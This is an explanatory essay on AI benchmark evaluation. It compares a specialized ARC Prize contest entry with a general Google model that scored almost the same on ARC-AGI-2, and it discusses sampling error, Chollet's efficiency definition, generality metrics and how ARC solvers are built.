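# Why equal benchmark scores mean different things for specialized ensembles and general AI models

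## Benchmark scores and the systems that earn them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run an AI system on the tasks and report the share it gets right. People then take that score as a sign of a broader ability, such as reasoning well or doing a certain kind of job. How far the score supports that conclusion depends a good deal on the kind of system tested. A system built to do well on one benchmark can get the same score as a model trained for all sorts of purposes and tested on that benchmark along with many others.

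In late 2026, two systems earned nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles that tests how well a system reasons about unfamiliar problems. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a large AI model for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists Argon at 91.3% in its *Results* table. On December 4, the foundation released the results of its yearly contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Yi-Chia Chen, who competes under the name Fields Model, took first place on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

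A company might want to know whether Argon could navigate an unfamiliar codebase, or a government might want to know whether it could help with a cyberattack. Argon's 91.3% on the puzzles might be weak or fairly strong evidence about such abilities. It is much less obvious that Chen's 91.25% is any evidence about whether Chen's system has them. To see why, it helps to know what the puzzles are and how each system came to be tested on them.

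### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, was later added to the name to avoid confusion with other benchmarks called ARC. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format.

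*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes that format. A task begins with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, usually shown to people as colours. The solver has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and produce the missing output grid for a test input.

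A made-up task, easier than most, has two demonstrations. In the first, the input is a black grid with two blue rectangular outlines, one bigger than the other, and a single red cell in the corner. The output is the same grid with the bigger outline filled in red. In the second, the input has three outlines and a single green cell, and the output has the biggest outline filled in green. The test grid has four outlines and a yellow cell. Most people will fill the biggest outline with yellow, because they infer from the two demonstrations that size matters and that the single cell shows which color to use.

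The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and at least one must match the answer in every cell. The second attempt helps when the solver has two candidate rules, in this case perhaps "the biggest outline" and "the outline farthest from the lone cell". Blind guessing is almost certain to fail, because even a three-by-three output can be filled in a billion ways.

According to Chollet and colleagues, the tasks require no language or facts about the world, only concepts that children acquire before about age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few objects. Each task follows its own logic, so people can't prepare for a particular one, but they can prepare for the format and the kinds of rules that tend to come up. Builders of Kaggle entries design them for ARC puzzles as a genre, even though each hidden puzzle is new to the entry.

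Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited members of the public, gave each task to between two and ten of them, and kept only tasks that at least two had solved. Some people can therefore solve each task without training, but an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100% on the whole set. This distinction matters when judging whether a system that scores 91% is superhuman or subhuman.

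ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, drops the grid-to-grid format. ARC Prize describes it as a set of video-game-like environments in which an agent must explore, plan and act over long stretches. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal, so it must also work out what counts as winning. A program that can only turn one grid into another cannot attempt these tasks.

### Hidden tasks and contest rules

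ARC Prize publishes some tasks and hides others to keep developers from training on the test answers, deliberately or by accident. Chollet and colleagues list 400 public training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, carried over from ARC-AGI-1, from which solvers can learn the format and the basic concepts they will need. ARC Prize then scores solvers on two hidden sets of 120 tasks each.

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the running leaderboard during a contest and for testing commercial models, and has never published it. Commercial models run on their owners' computers, so testing one means sending the tasks there, and Chollet and colleagues accept that this carries some risk of a leak. Scores on the private set determine the Kaggle prizes, and no outside company receives that set.

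Kaggle's conditions make a fully private set workable. Entrants submit a notebook, a file of code that Kaggle runs on its own machines. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rules forbid internet access during the evaluation, and ARC Prize says this excludes any system that calls GPT or Claude. Entrants who want a prize must also publish their own code and methods under a licence close to public domain before they receive their official private scores. Any code they borrow must carry a licence that at least allows public sharing. The target was 85%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed it and shared a $150,000 bonus.

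The contest also limits computing power. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gave the limit for Kaggle systems as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. ARC Prize has since replaced that figure with "competition-specific compute constraints", so the 2026 limit may have been different, but it was still small by the standards of commercial models.

### How equal the two scores are

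None of these conditions applied to Argon. It ran on Google's computers and was tested on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's leaderboard chart includes any system whose run cost less than $10,000, which is 200 times the old Kaggle cap. That figure is only an upper limit on the cost of Argon's run. For a rough comparison, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran the model on a mix of other benchmarks in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Each task cost $1.99 at Google's introductory half price, and would cost $3.98 without the discount. ARC puzzles may cost more or less than those tasks. If they cost about the same, Argon used five to ten times as much money per puzzle as the old Kaggle cap allowed.

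The two systems solved different puzzles on different budgets, and both differences probably favour Argon. A leak of the tasks to Google could only have raised Argon's score, though there is no evidence that one happened. Systems on the leaderboard also generally do better with more reasoning time, up to a point. Judged only on ARC-AGI-2 performance for the money, Chen's result would look stronger.

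Kaggle runs each entry on both hidden sets, 240 tasks in all, so Chen's system also has a semi-private score that could in principle be compared with Argon's on the same tasks. However, entrants see their semi-private score during the contest and can adjust their systems to it. By Faisal's count, the 2026 contests on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 together drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about twelve per team. The private score is less affected by such adjustments, but it comes from different tasks than Argon's score.

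Then there is luck. The 120 tasks in a hidden set are a sample of all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that someone could have written, and another 120 would have given a somewhat different score. If a system solves a share *p* of such puzzles in the long run, and the tasks are independent of one another, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks (the typical distance between the score and *p*) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

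With *p* at 0.9125 and *n* at 120, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% range around Chen's score is about twice that in each direction, or roughly 86% to 96%. For the difference between two scores on separate sets, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 3.6 points. The gap between Fields Model and Argon is 0.05 points, and it might be zero, since both scores could come from solving 109.5 of 120 tasks, which is 91.25%, or 91.3% to one decimal place. A task can have more than one test grid, which would explain the half.

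An exact tie would not mean much either. Suppose one system would solve 88% of such puzzles in the long run and the other 94%. The second would fail half as often, which would matter a lot to anyone relying on it, but a tie on a pair of 120-task sets would not be surprising. The data are consistent with equal ability at ARC-AGI-2 or a moderate advantage for either side. However, Chen's score is more than two standard errors above the 85% target, and sampling error cannot explain the rise from 24% last year to 91% this year.

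Scores near the top of a test also leave little room for systems to differ. In ARC Prize's table, ten of the entries from June to November 2026 have the same score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but they range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are now approaching the maximum too, and a tie at 91% is weaker evidence that two systems are equally capable than a tie at 50% would have been.

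### General models, specialized systems and mixtures

All of this concerns how well the two systems solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. If someone reduced sampling error by writing more puzzles, matched the budgets, and found that the scores still agreed, the systems would still be different kinds of thing. The usual terms for these kinds are loose enough that they need clearer definitions.

A *general model*, such as Argon, is trained for many kinds of task and not built for the benchmark in question. A *specialized system* has a design, training data or search procedure chosen to score well on one benchmark or one narrow family of tasks. ARC Prize calls the Kaggle entries "purpose-built". The word "specialized" is not a criticism here, and it does not imply that the system memorized anything. Chen's system solved about 110 puzzles it had never seen, offline and without human help. EconoTimes' *Chen’s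 ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test.

An *ensemble* is several solvers run on the same task, with a rule that chooses or combines their answers. ARC suits ensembles because it allows two attempts, so when two solvers disagree, the system can submit one answer from each. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, gives an example from 2026. Their solver AlexNot contains no neural network and looks for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks. It got through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware, which left time to run the winning neural system of 2025 as well. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, while the neural system had won with 24.03%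 by itself. These three figures come from different sets of tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but some gain is expected because two solvers that fail on different puzzles can solve more between them than either can alone.

A *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it input, keeps its memory, runs its tools and submits its answers. It can be very simple for a grid puzzle, but in a long game it must determine what information the model still has after several hundred moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness that lets a model select notes to carry forward. The alternative is an adapter from the model's provider, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The choice between the two can change a score drastically.

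Some systems belong to more than one of these kinds. Two NVIDIA researchers built the neural system that won in 2025, and NVIDIA reports that they fine-tuned a variant of an existing model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). An entrant can do this with any open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are free to download, because the model file can be included in the notebook and run without internet access. A Kaggle entry may therefore contain a general model. The company Poetiq instead built a solver for ARC tasks around commercial general models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the solver runs the code it gets from them, checks it, repairs the errors and combines several independent runs. This makes it both a harness and an ensemble, and it relies on a general model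 for much of the reasoning.

By the definitions above, NVIDIA's entry and Poetiq's solver are both specialized systems, because their developers chose the parts with ARC in mind. The general model inside either one may be able to do many other things, but the whole system earned the score, and that system may be able to solve only ARC puzzles.

Success in several contests can reflect the range of the competitor rather than the range of any one system. Chen also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, but the two contests take separate submissions and list them under the competitor's name. Chen can clearly build strong systems for more than one kind of test. Unless the two entries share most of their working parts, however, the second-place finish does not show that Fields Model, the program that solved the grids, is general enough to learn to play the games.

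## Skill, capability and generality defined

Judging whether Fields Model is general enough for the ARC-AGI-3 games requires distinguishing generality from skill and capability. *Skill* is how well a system performs a particular task. *Capability* is roughly how difficult a problem the system can solve. *Generality* is how evenly its ability extends across different kinds of task at a given level of difficulty. A score of 91% on ARC-AGI-2 measures skill at ARC puzzles. Whether it is also evidence about generality depends partly on how the system acquired that skill.

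### Why skill can mislead

In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a machine would have to plan, reason and learn to play chess well, because people use those abilities to play. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, but neither the machine nor the lessons from building it carried over to anything except similar board games. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced ARC, explains why the researchers' expectation was reasonable for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, using an ability to learn that would have worked for many other things. A machine can reach the same level without any such ability.

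His argument has four steps:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on its priors (what it contains about the task before it meets it) and its experience (what it learns about the task in training), as well as on its ability to generalize.
2. Developers who know the task in advance can supply as much of either as they like.
3. More priors or more experience can raise the system's skill without making it any better at handling something new.
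4. High skill at a task known in advance is therefore no proof that a system can acquire new skills.

To illustrate the role of priors, Chollet imagines an engineer who solves an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program passes, but only because the engineer did the thinking. To illustrate the role of experience, he describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. With enough data it can master the game, even though it barely generalizes.

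His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of playing the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. It is clearly true of some data, such as more recordings of the same game, but data about many different tasks might well make a system better at new ones. Developers of general models are counting on this, and Chollet himself acknowledged that deep learning might turn out to generalize better than it seemed to in 2019. This step is therefore a bigger concern for a system built around one benchmark than for a model like Argon.

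A high score neither proves nor disproves general ability. Chollet makes an exception for tests of how well a system learns many unfamiliar skills, and he designed ARC to be one. In the same paper he remarks, without giving figures, that winning models on Kaggle "are often overly specialized for the specific benchmark they won".

### What the developer already knew

Machine-learning researchers usually measure generalization by training a system on some examples and testing it on others. Chollet calls success on the new examples "system-centric" generalization, because they only have to be new to the system. He thinks this ignores too much, including what the developer already knew. Suppose an engineer studies 500 photographs of cats and dogs and writes rules by hand for telling them apart. The finished program has never processed a photograph, so all 500 are new to it. But labeling them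 correctly is poor evidence that it can generalize, because the engineer used those same photographs to write the rules.

*Developer-aware generalization* is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. This amounts to treating the developer as part of the system. In the example, only photographs outside the 500 would count.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalize at all, because it never has to handle a situation that wasn't foreseen. Local generalization covers new examples of a familiar kind, such as more cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a range of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization covers entirely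 new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization over the range of tasks that people deal with.

The private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 were new to both Yi-Chia Chen and Fields Model, so solving them was developer-aware generalization. It is less clear how broad that generalization was. The variety of the puzzles suggests it was broad, but Chen could prepare for them as a genre, so someone could reasonably call the private ones new examples of a familiar kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the same problem for Chollet's whole approach, since a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class.

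### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors, its experience and how much generalization the tasks require. In simplified notation, a system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in its scope, of

*value* × *skill* × Σ [*probability* × *generalization difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)].

The *scope* is the set of tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that the evaluator cares about. *Value* is how much the evaluator cares about each task, and *skill* is the level that counts as solving it. The sum covers the courses of training that get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability, so a learner that only sometimes succeeds gets a lower result.

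The remaining terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Let H(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and H(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that produces *x* with *y* to work from. *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches the required skill. *IS*₀ is the system before training, and *IS*ₜ is the system at training step *t*. *Train* is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. Then

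*priors* = [H(*Sol*) − H(*Sol* | *IS*₀)] / H(*Sol*)

*experience* = Σₜ [H(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ) − H(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ, *data*ₜ)] / H(*Sol*)

*generalization difficulty* = H(*Sol* | *Train*, *IS*₀) / H(*Sol*).

Priors are the share of the solution the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, added up step by step. Information that a slow learner has to see twice counts twice.

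Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the original system and the best program for the training situations. (Chollet describes it as the share that these two "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the formula.) He illustrates it with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A very short program, "true if the number is positive", fits both but fails on a test point of −0.1 labelled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

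An example with invented numbers shows how the formula distinguishes between systems with equal skill. Three hypothetical systems always reach the required level on the same task, so only the last fraction differs.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
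| System with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three could get the same benchmark score. Priors and experience add up to 1 for both the fast learner and the system with the built-in solution, but the fast learner rates ten times as high because the other system had very little left to generalize.

Only relevant knowledge counts as priors. A general model's knowledge of French poetry hardly affects its result on grid puzzles, however much room it takes up. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the system, so it doesn't reflect the gap between Argon's likely cost per puzzle and the Kaggle limit. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add.

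### Capability and generality as separate numbers

A single figure for intelligence may not show whether a system is excellent at a few things or passable at many. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed two figures instead. Both are derived from a curve of success against difficulty, and they can describe a system's final performance without explaining how the system acquired it.

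Let *h* be the difficulty of a task and ψ(*h*) the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

The spread depends on where that area lies:

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*.

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. For a given capability, it is highest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks.

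Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. Agent A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it. Its capability is 5. *M* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, and the generality is infinite. Agent B solves half of the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but *M* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. Agent C fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything above it. Its capability is again 5, but its spread is about 7.1 and its generality is about 0.14. The paper's normalized version of the metric gives the three agents +1, 0 and −1.

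If each level has the same number of tasks, all three agents score 50% on the test, but this average doesn't show which tasks each would fail. If Agent A succeeds at one task of difficulty 4, we can infer that it can do all easier tasks. The same inference would be unjustified for Agent B, because B might be guessing, or it might have mastered half of the kinds of task and be unable to do the rest.

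An assistant that could do every trivial task and nothing else would have infinite generality but little capability, so an evaluator needs to measure both.

One of the paper's experiments resembles the comparison between specialized and general systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed results from 48 people and 12 programs on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. They measured the difficulty of each series by its computational complexity. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. These programs solved some difficult series with the right kind of pattern but failed simple ones with other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a program-synthesis system not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures.

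The results depend on how one measures difficulty. When the researchers applied two difficulty measures to 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most capable program changed with the measure, and so did the most general. Researchers can also estimate difficulty statistically from the results of many test-takers, but the estimate then depends on who took the test.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A solver that handled every ARC puzzle up to some difficulty would have infinite generality on a test of only ARC puzzles. A test of whether it is general in the ordinary sense would also have to include other kinds of tasks.

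### Four hard cases

By Chollet's definition, a chess engine like Deep Blue has great skill but almost no intelligence, because its builders supplied the solution. Under Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' definition, an engine's generality depends on which other tasks are in the test. They analysed two computer chess championships, treating each opponent as a task and the opponent's final score as the task's difficulty. Engines that could beat strong opponents could mostly beat weak ones too. The mean normalized generality was 0.73 in one championship and 0.41 in the other, though the paper's table and a caption disagree about which was higher.

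A perfect chess engine is general only within chess. Suppose it takes a test with equal numbers of chess, translation and geometry problems at every difficulty from 0 to 10. It solves only the chess problems, which are a third of the total at each level, so its capability is 3.3 and its spread is 4.7. On the chess problems alone, its capability would be 10 and its spread 0.

If someone leaked the hidden ARC tasks, a lookup table of the answers would score 100%. It would also have maximum capability and generality on those tasks, because the metric does not depend on how a system gets its answers.

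Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorizing from knowing by how a system's size grows with the number of different answers it can produce. A system memorizes if it has to grow with the number of answers, and it "knows" the domain if it can produce ever more of them while staying the same size. A multiplication table needs a new entry for every pair of numbers, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and work for any pair.

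Choi applies this to "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that stores a reply for every possible conversation up to some length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But a lookup table for a 120-task benchmark would fit on a phone, so the practical defence is to keep the tasks secret. Choi's test also doesn't measure breadth, since a program that can only do long multiplication passes it.

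Two students score 90% on an exam. One read the textbook, and the other spent a year practising old papers with a tutor. Chollet points out that designers of intelligence tests assume people don't practise for them. In his formula, the coached student's extra experience lowers their result for this exam. But the formula averages over a wide range of tasks, and one exam would hardly change the average. Coaching makes the score weaker evidence of ability in other subjects, without making the student any less able. The same is true of a general model inside a specialized ARC system.

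Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which works out how to do a task, from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, an engine looks at an ARC puzzle and writes a program to solve it. The engine is the intelligent system, and the program only has the skill. By the same reasoning, a general model that wrote a good ARC solver would deserve credit for acquiring the skill, even if the solver could do nothing else. If a person chose the method, tried fifty versions and told the model what to fix, the person and the model would share the credit.

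Which system counts as intelligent also depends on what "the task" means. If the task is a single puzzle, the intelligent system is Fields Model, because it has to work out each answer from a few demonstrations. If the task is to do well on ARC-AGI-2, the intelligent system is Chen, and Fields Model is the skill program. Both descriptions are correct, but the 91.25% score is evidence that Fields Model can infer unfamiliar rules in coloured grids under the first, and mostly evidence about Chen under the second.

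### Can efficiency be measured, and does it matter?

No one can calculate Chollet's formula for a real model, because it requires finding the shortest program that performs a given task, and there is no general method for doing that. Even a rough estimate of a model's priors would require knowing how much of the solution was already in its training data, which may include much of the internet.

Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing the intelligence of systems only when their priors are similar. The priors of Argon and Fields Model are probably very different, so by his rule their scores should not be used to rank them by intelligence. He wants benchmark designers to control what they can by hiding the test tasks, limiting the training data for each task and listing the knowledge that the tasks assume. An outside evaluator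 can do all of that but cannot control what Google trained Argon on, so the formula is more useful as a list of things to ask about than as something to compute.

Others object that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a language model that can no longer learn because its parameters are frozen. If the model still consistently solves problems of a certain kind, the paper counts it as intelligent in that domain and treats the speed of learning as a separate matter. A user with such problems would probably agree, and so would a safety evaluator, since a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is dangerous however many examples it needed to learn how.

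In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) adds that children are often better learners than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency implies that intelligence declines with age. This objection has some force against Chollet's formula, which would count adults' greater knowledge against them. Chen also notes that one student may learn the first 90% of a subject faster than another but the rest more slowly. Chollet would answer by fixing the required skill level in advance, but the students' ranking would then depend on the level chosen. A further criticism, that the definition presupposes unlimited data and computing power, is nearly the reverse of Chollet's position. He wants to control for data because developers can use it to raise a system's skill.

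Efficiency matters more when the task is new. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the best defence of Chollet's definition is that high scores on familiar tasks can hide a failure to transfer to unfamiliar ones. Users keep coming up with new tasks, and safety evaluators can't test every harmful one. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a particular task done. Someone who only needs ARC puzzles solved should use whichever system solves them at the lowest cost. A company with an unfamiliar codebase does face a new task, but it can avoid much of the argument about efficiency by testing the systems on code.

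### Measuring breadth instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind such attempts: that systems should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains performance (realism). They keep only generality. Part of their evidence is that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably do better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences, or on practical tests such as extracting names from text. The LMArena comparison is weaker evidence than the practical tests because people's preferences also reflect tone and formatting.

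They first define generality as average performance over a whole "environment" of tasks. By that definition, Agents A, B and C from the earlier example are equally general. They then argue that an average is not enough and adopt the reciprocal of spread, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But they calculate spread with a different formula. It gives a spread of about 3.2 for Agent A, 6.5 for Agent B and 3.2 for Agent C, so an agent that can do only the easy half of the tasks gets the same generality score as one that can do only the hard half. The 2021 formula avoids this and is the better one to use.

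The case for breadth doesn't depend on that formula. In one step of their derivation, Dhar and colleagues split the error in estimating a model's performance across an environment into two parts. One shrinks with more examples of each task, and the other shrinks only with more tasks. If ARC puzzles count as one kind of task, another 10,000 of them would make the ARC score very precise but wouldn't reduce the error from testing too few tasks.

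Developers can also achieve breadth one task at a time. Chollet objected to benchmarks with many tasks because developers still know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each. An ensemble with a separate specialist for each of fifty known tasks could have an excellent average and be useless on a fifty-first. Dhar and colleagues would have evaluators choose a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test. If developers can't predict the sample, this comes close to what Chollet wants. The main remaining difference is whether to account for priors and experience. Breadth seems more practical for deciding what a system can be trusted to do, or what harm it could cause, because nobody has to work out what was in the training data.

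### Graded scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality on a rough scale instead of with a formula, from G.0, for no ability in any domain, to G.5, for every human cognitive task. A G.1 system masters one task, and a G.2 system masters a closely related set of tasks. A G.3 system succeeds in domains that draw on different abilities, and a G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

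The grades are meant to help regulators. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a specialized system can cause serious problems in its own domain but is unlikely to cause them across many sectors, so rules for that domain may be enough. A general system can carry risks from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly in unplanned uses.

The scale has no test or passing score, so assigning a grade takes judgement. Fields Model would be at G.1 if solving ARC puzzles counts as one task, or G.2 if the puzzles count as a family of related tasks. Argon, as a general model, belongs at G.3 or above. The two systems' grades differ even though their ARC-AGI-2 scores are nearly equal, because the grades depend on what each system can do besides the puzzles.

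## Search programs and ensembles built for one benchmark

The other tasks a specialized system could do depend on how it works. Most specialized ARC solvers either search for a program that reproduces the demonstrations or train a neural network to write the output grid directly. Many of the best entries run several solvers together, which can raise the score a lot without giving any solver a new ability.

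### Searching for a program

Someone could presumably write a program to carry out the rule of any ARC puzzle. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, starts from this assumption and describes a "horribly inefficient" solver that should succeed with enough computing power. The solver tries one program after another on the demonstration inputs until it finds one that produces every demonstration output. It then runs that program on the test input.

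Very few short programs in an ordinary programming language do anything sensible to a grid. Developers therefore write a domain-specific language, a small set of operations suited to the problem, and search only combinations of those. For the invented puzzle with the outlines, four operations would be enough: find the objects, select the biggest, get the colour of the smallest, and fill the biggest with that colour.

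Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes as "icecuber", won the first ARC contest on Kaggle in 2020 with this method. Wind wrote 142 operations by hand, and the program applied them to the demonstration grids, then to the results, for up to four steps. There are about 400 million ways to chain four of 142 operations, but many chains produce the same grids, so the program merged those instead of following each separately. The program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks without any machine learning.

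In Chollet's terms, the program was nearly all priors. Wind had studied the public puzzles and based the operations on what tends to happen in them. The program still had to find the right combination of operations for puzzles Wind had never seen, so it generalized, but only to rules it could express with a few operations.

The organizers of later ARC contests found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one 2020 entry. They concluded that roughly half the test was open to brute-force search and designed ARC-AGI-2 to be more resistant to it. Its puzzles often combine several interacting rules, so solving them tends to take longer programs. In Wind's language, each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains by 142.

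One response is to let a neural network suggest promising programs. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a system that also trains on its own failures. A program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle correctly solves a puzzle with the same input and that output, so the system can use it as a training example. This worked better than pure search with the same number of attempts, but the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chollet and colleagues list Barbadillo fifth in the 2025 contest with 6.53%, so that score presumably came from a different solver.

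AlexNot did better with an evolutionary search for short programs, which Case and Danger guided with hand-built pattern-matchers. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%) at $0.000035 per task. But developers can look at the public tasks, so this score is weaker evidence than a score on hidden ones.

### Training on each puzzle

By 2025 the leading entries relied on neural networks. That year's winner, NVARC, was an ensemble. ARC Prize describes it as an improved version of the 2024 winners' design combined with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a very small network trained only on ARC puzzles. NVARC cost about $0.20 a task, by ARC Prize's figures.

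The main part of NVARC began as Qwen3, an open-weight language model that can write essays and software. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC's developers trained the version they later released on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles. About 90% of the puzzles were synthetic, and a language model wrote these and their code. The developers also cut the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols (the ten colours, a line break and a few markers), so it can no longer output English.

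The released system handles each puzzle in five steps:

1. It makes 128 altered copies of the demonstrations by rotating, mirroring and recolouring them, and trains a small add-on to the network on these copies. This is test-time training, and each puzzle gets a fresh add-on.
2. It prepares 16 altered views of the test input.
3. For each view, it builds output grids cell by cell and drops any whose probability falls to 0.2 or below. The probabilities of different grids can't add up to more than 1, so each view yields at most four candidates.
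4. It turns the candidates back to the original orientation and colours, then computes how probable each one is in eight new views.
5. It ranks the candidates by how often the search found them, minus a penalty for low probability in the new views, and submits the top two.

The last two steps use the fact that a correct answer should stay correct when the whole puzzle is rotated or its colours are swapped. A mistake is less likely to persist through all of these changes.

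This system takes about 9 to 23 minutes per task on one graphics card. Kaggle allows four cards for twelve hours to solve 240 tasks, an average of 12 minutes of one card's time per task, so a large part of the engineering is fitting the work into the time limit.

Nguyen and Trinh also tested whether more training would help. They trained the released model further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, and its average score on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They then wrote a domain-specific language, used it to generate 12,000 rules with distinct behavior, and made 95,993 new puzzles from those rules. The models trained on these puzzles learned to fit them but did not get better at real tasks, and none beat the model trained on real tasks.

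The new puzzles obviously differed from real ones. All had six colours and a colour key along the border, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation tasks. The experiment suggests that a grid model gains from practice on puzzles that resemble the test, and that a large variety of rules is not enough. It is only one attempt at synthetic data, though, and NVARC's developers had more success with theirs.

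### What Fields Model might contain

News coverage of the 2026 contest gives Fields Model's score but not its design. Faisal credits that year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but doesn't link either to Chen, and EconoTimes describes only the test. It is therefore unclear whether Fields Model is built on an open-weight general model. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so anyone can check Chen's code to find out.

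In the same year, Nguyen and Trinh worked under the contest's limits with such a model, Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons in words before it answers. The graphics cards could generate about 62,000 tokens (pieces of words) per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two. Their score on the semi-private set rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because they managed the model's time better. The original model had already scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's test without the twelve-hour limit, so the engineering mainly helped it solve a similar share of the puzzles in time.

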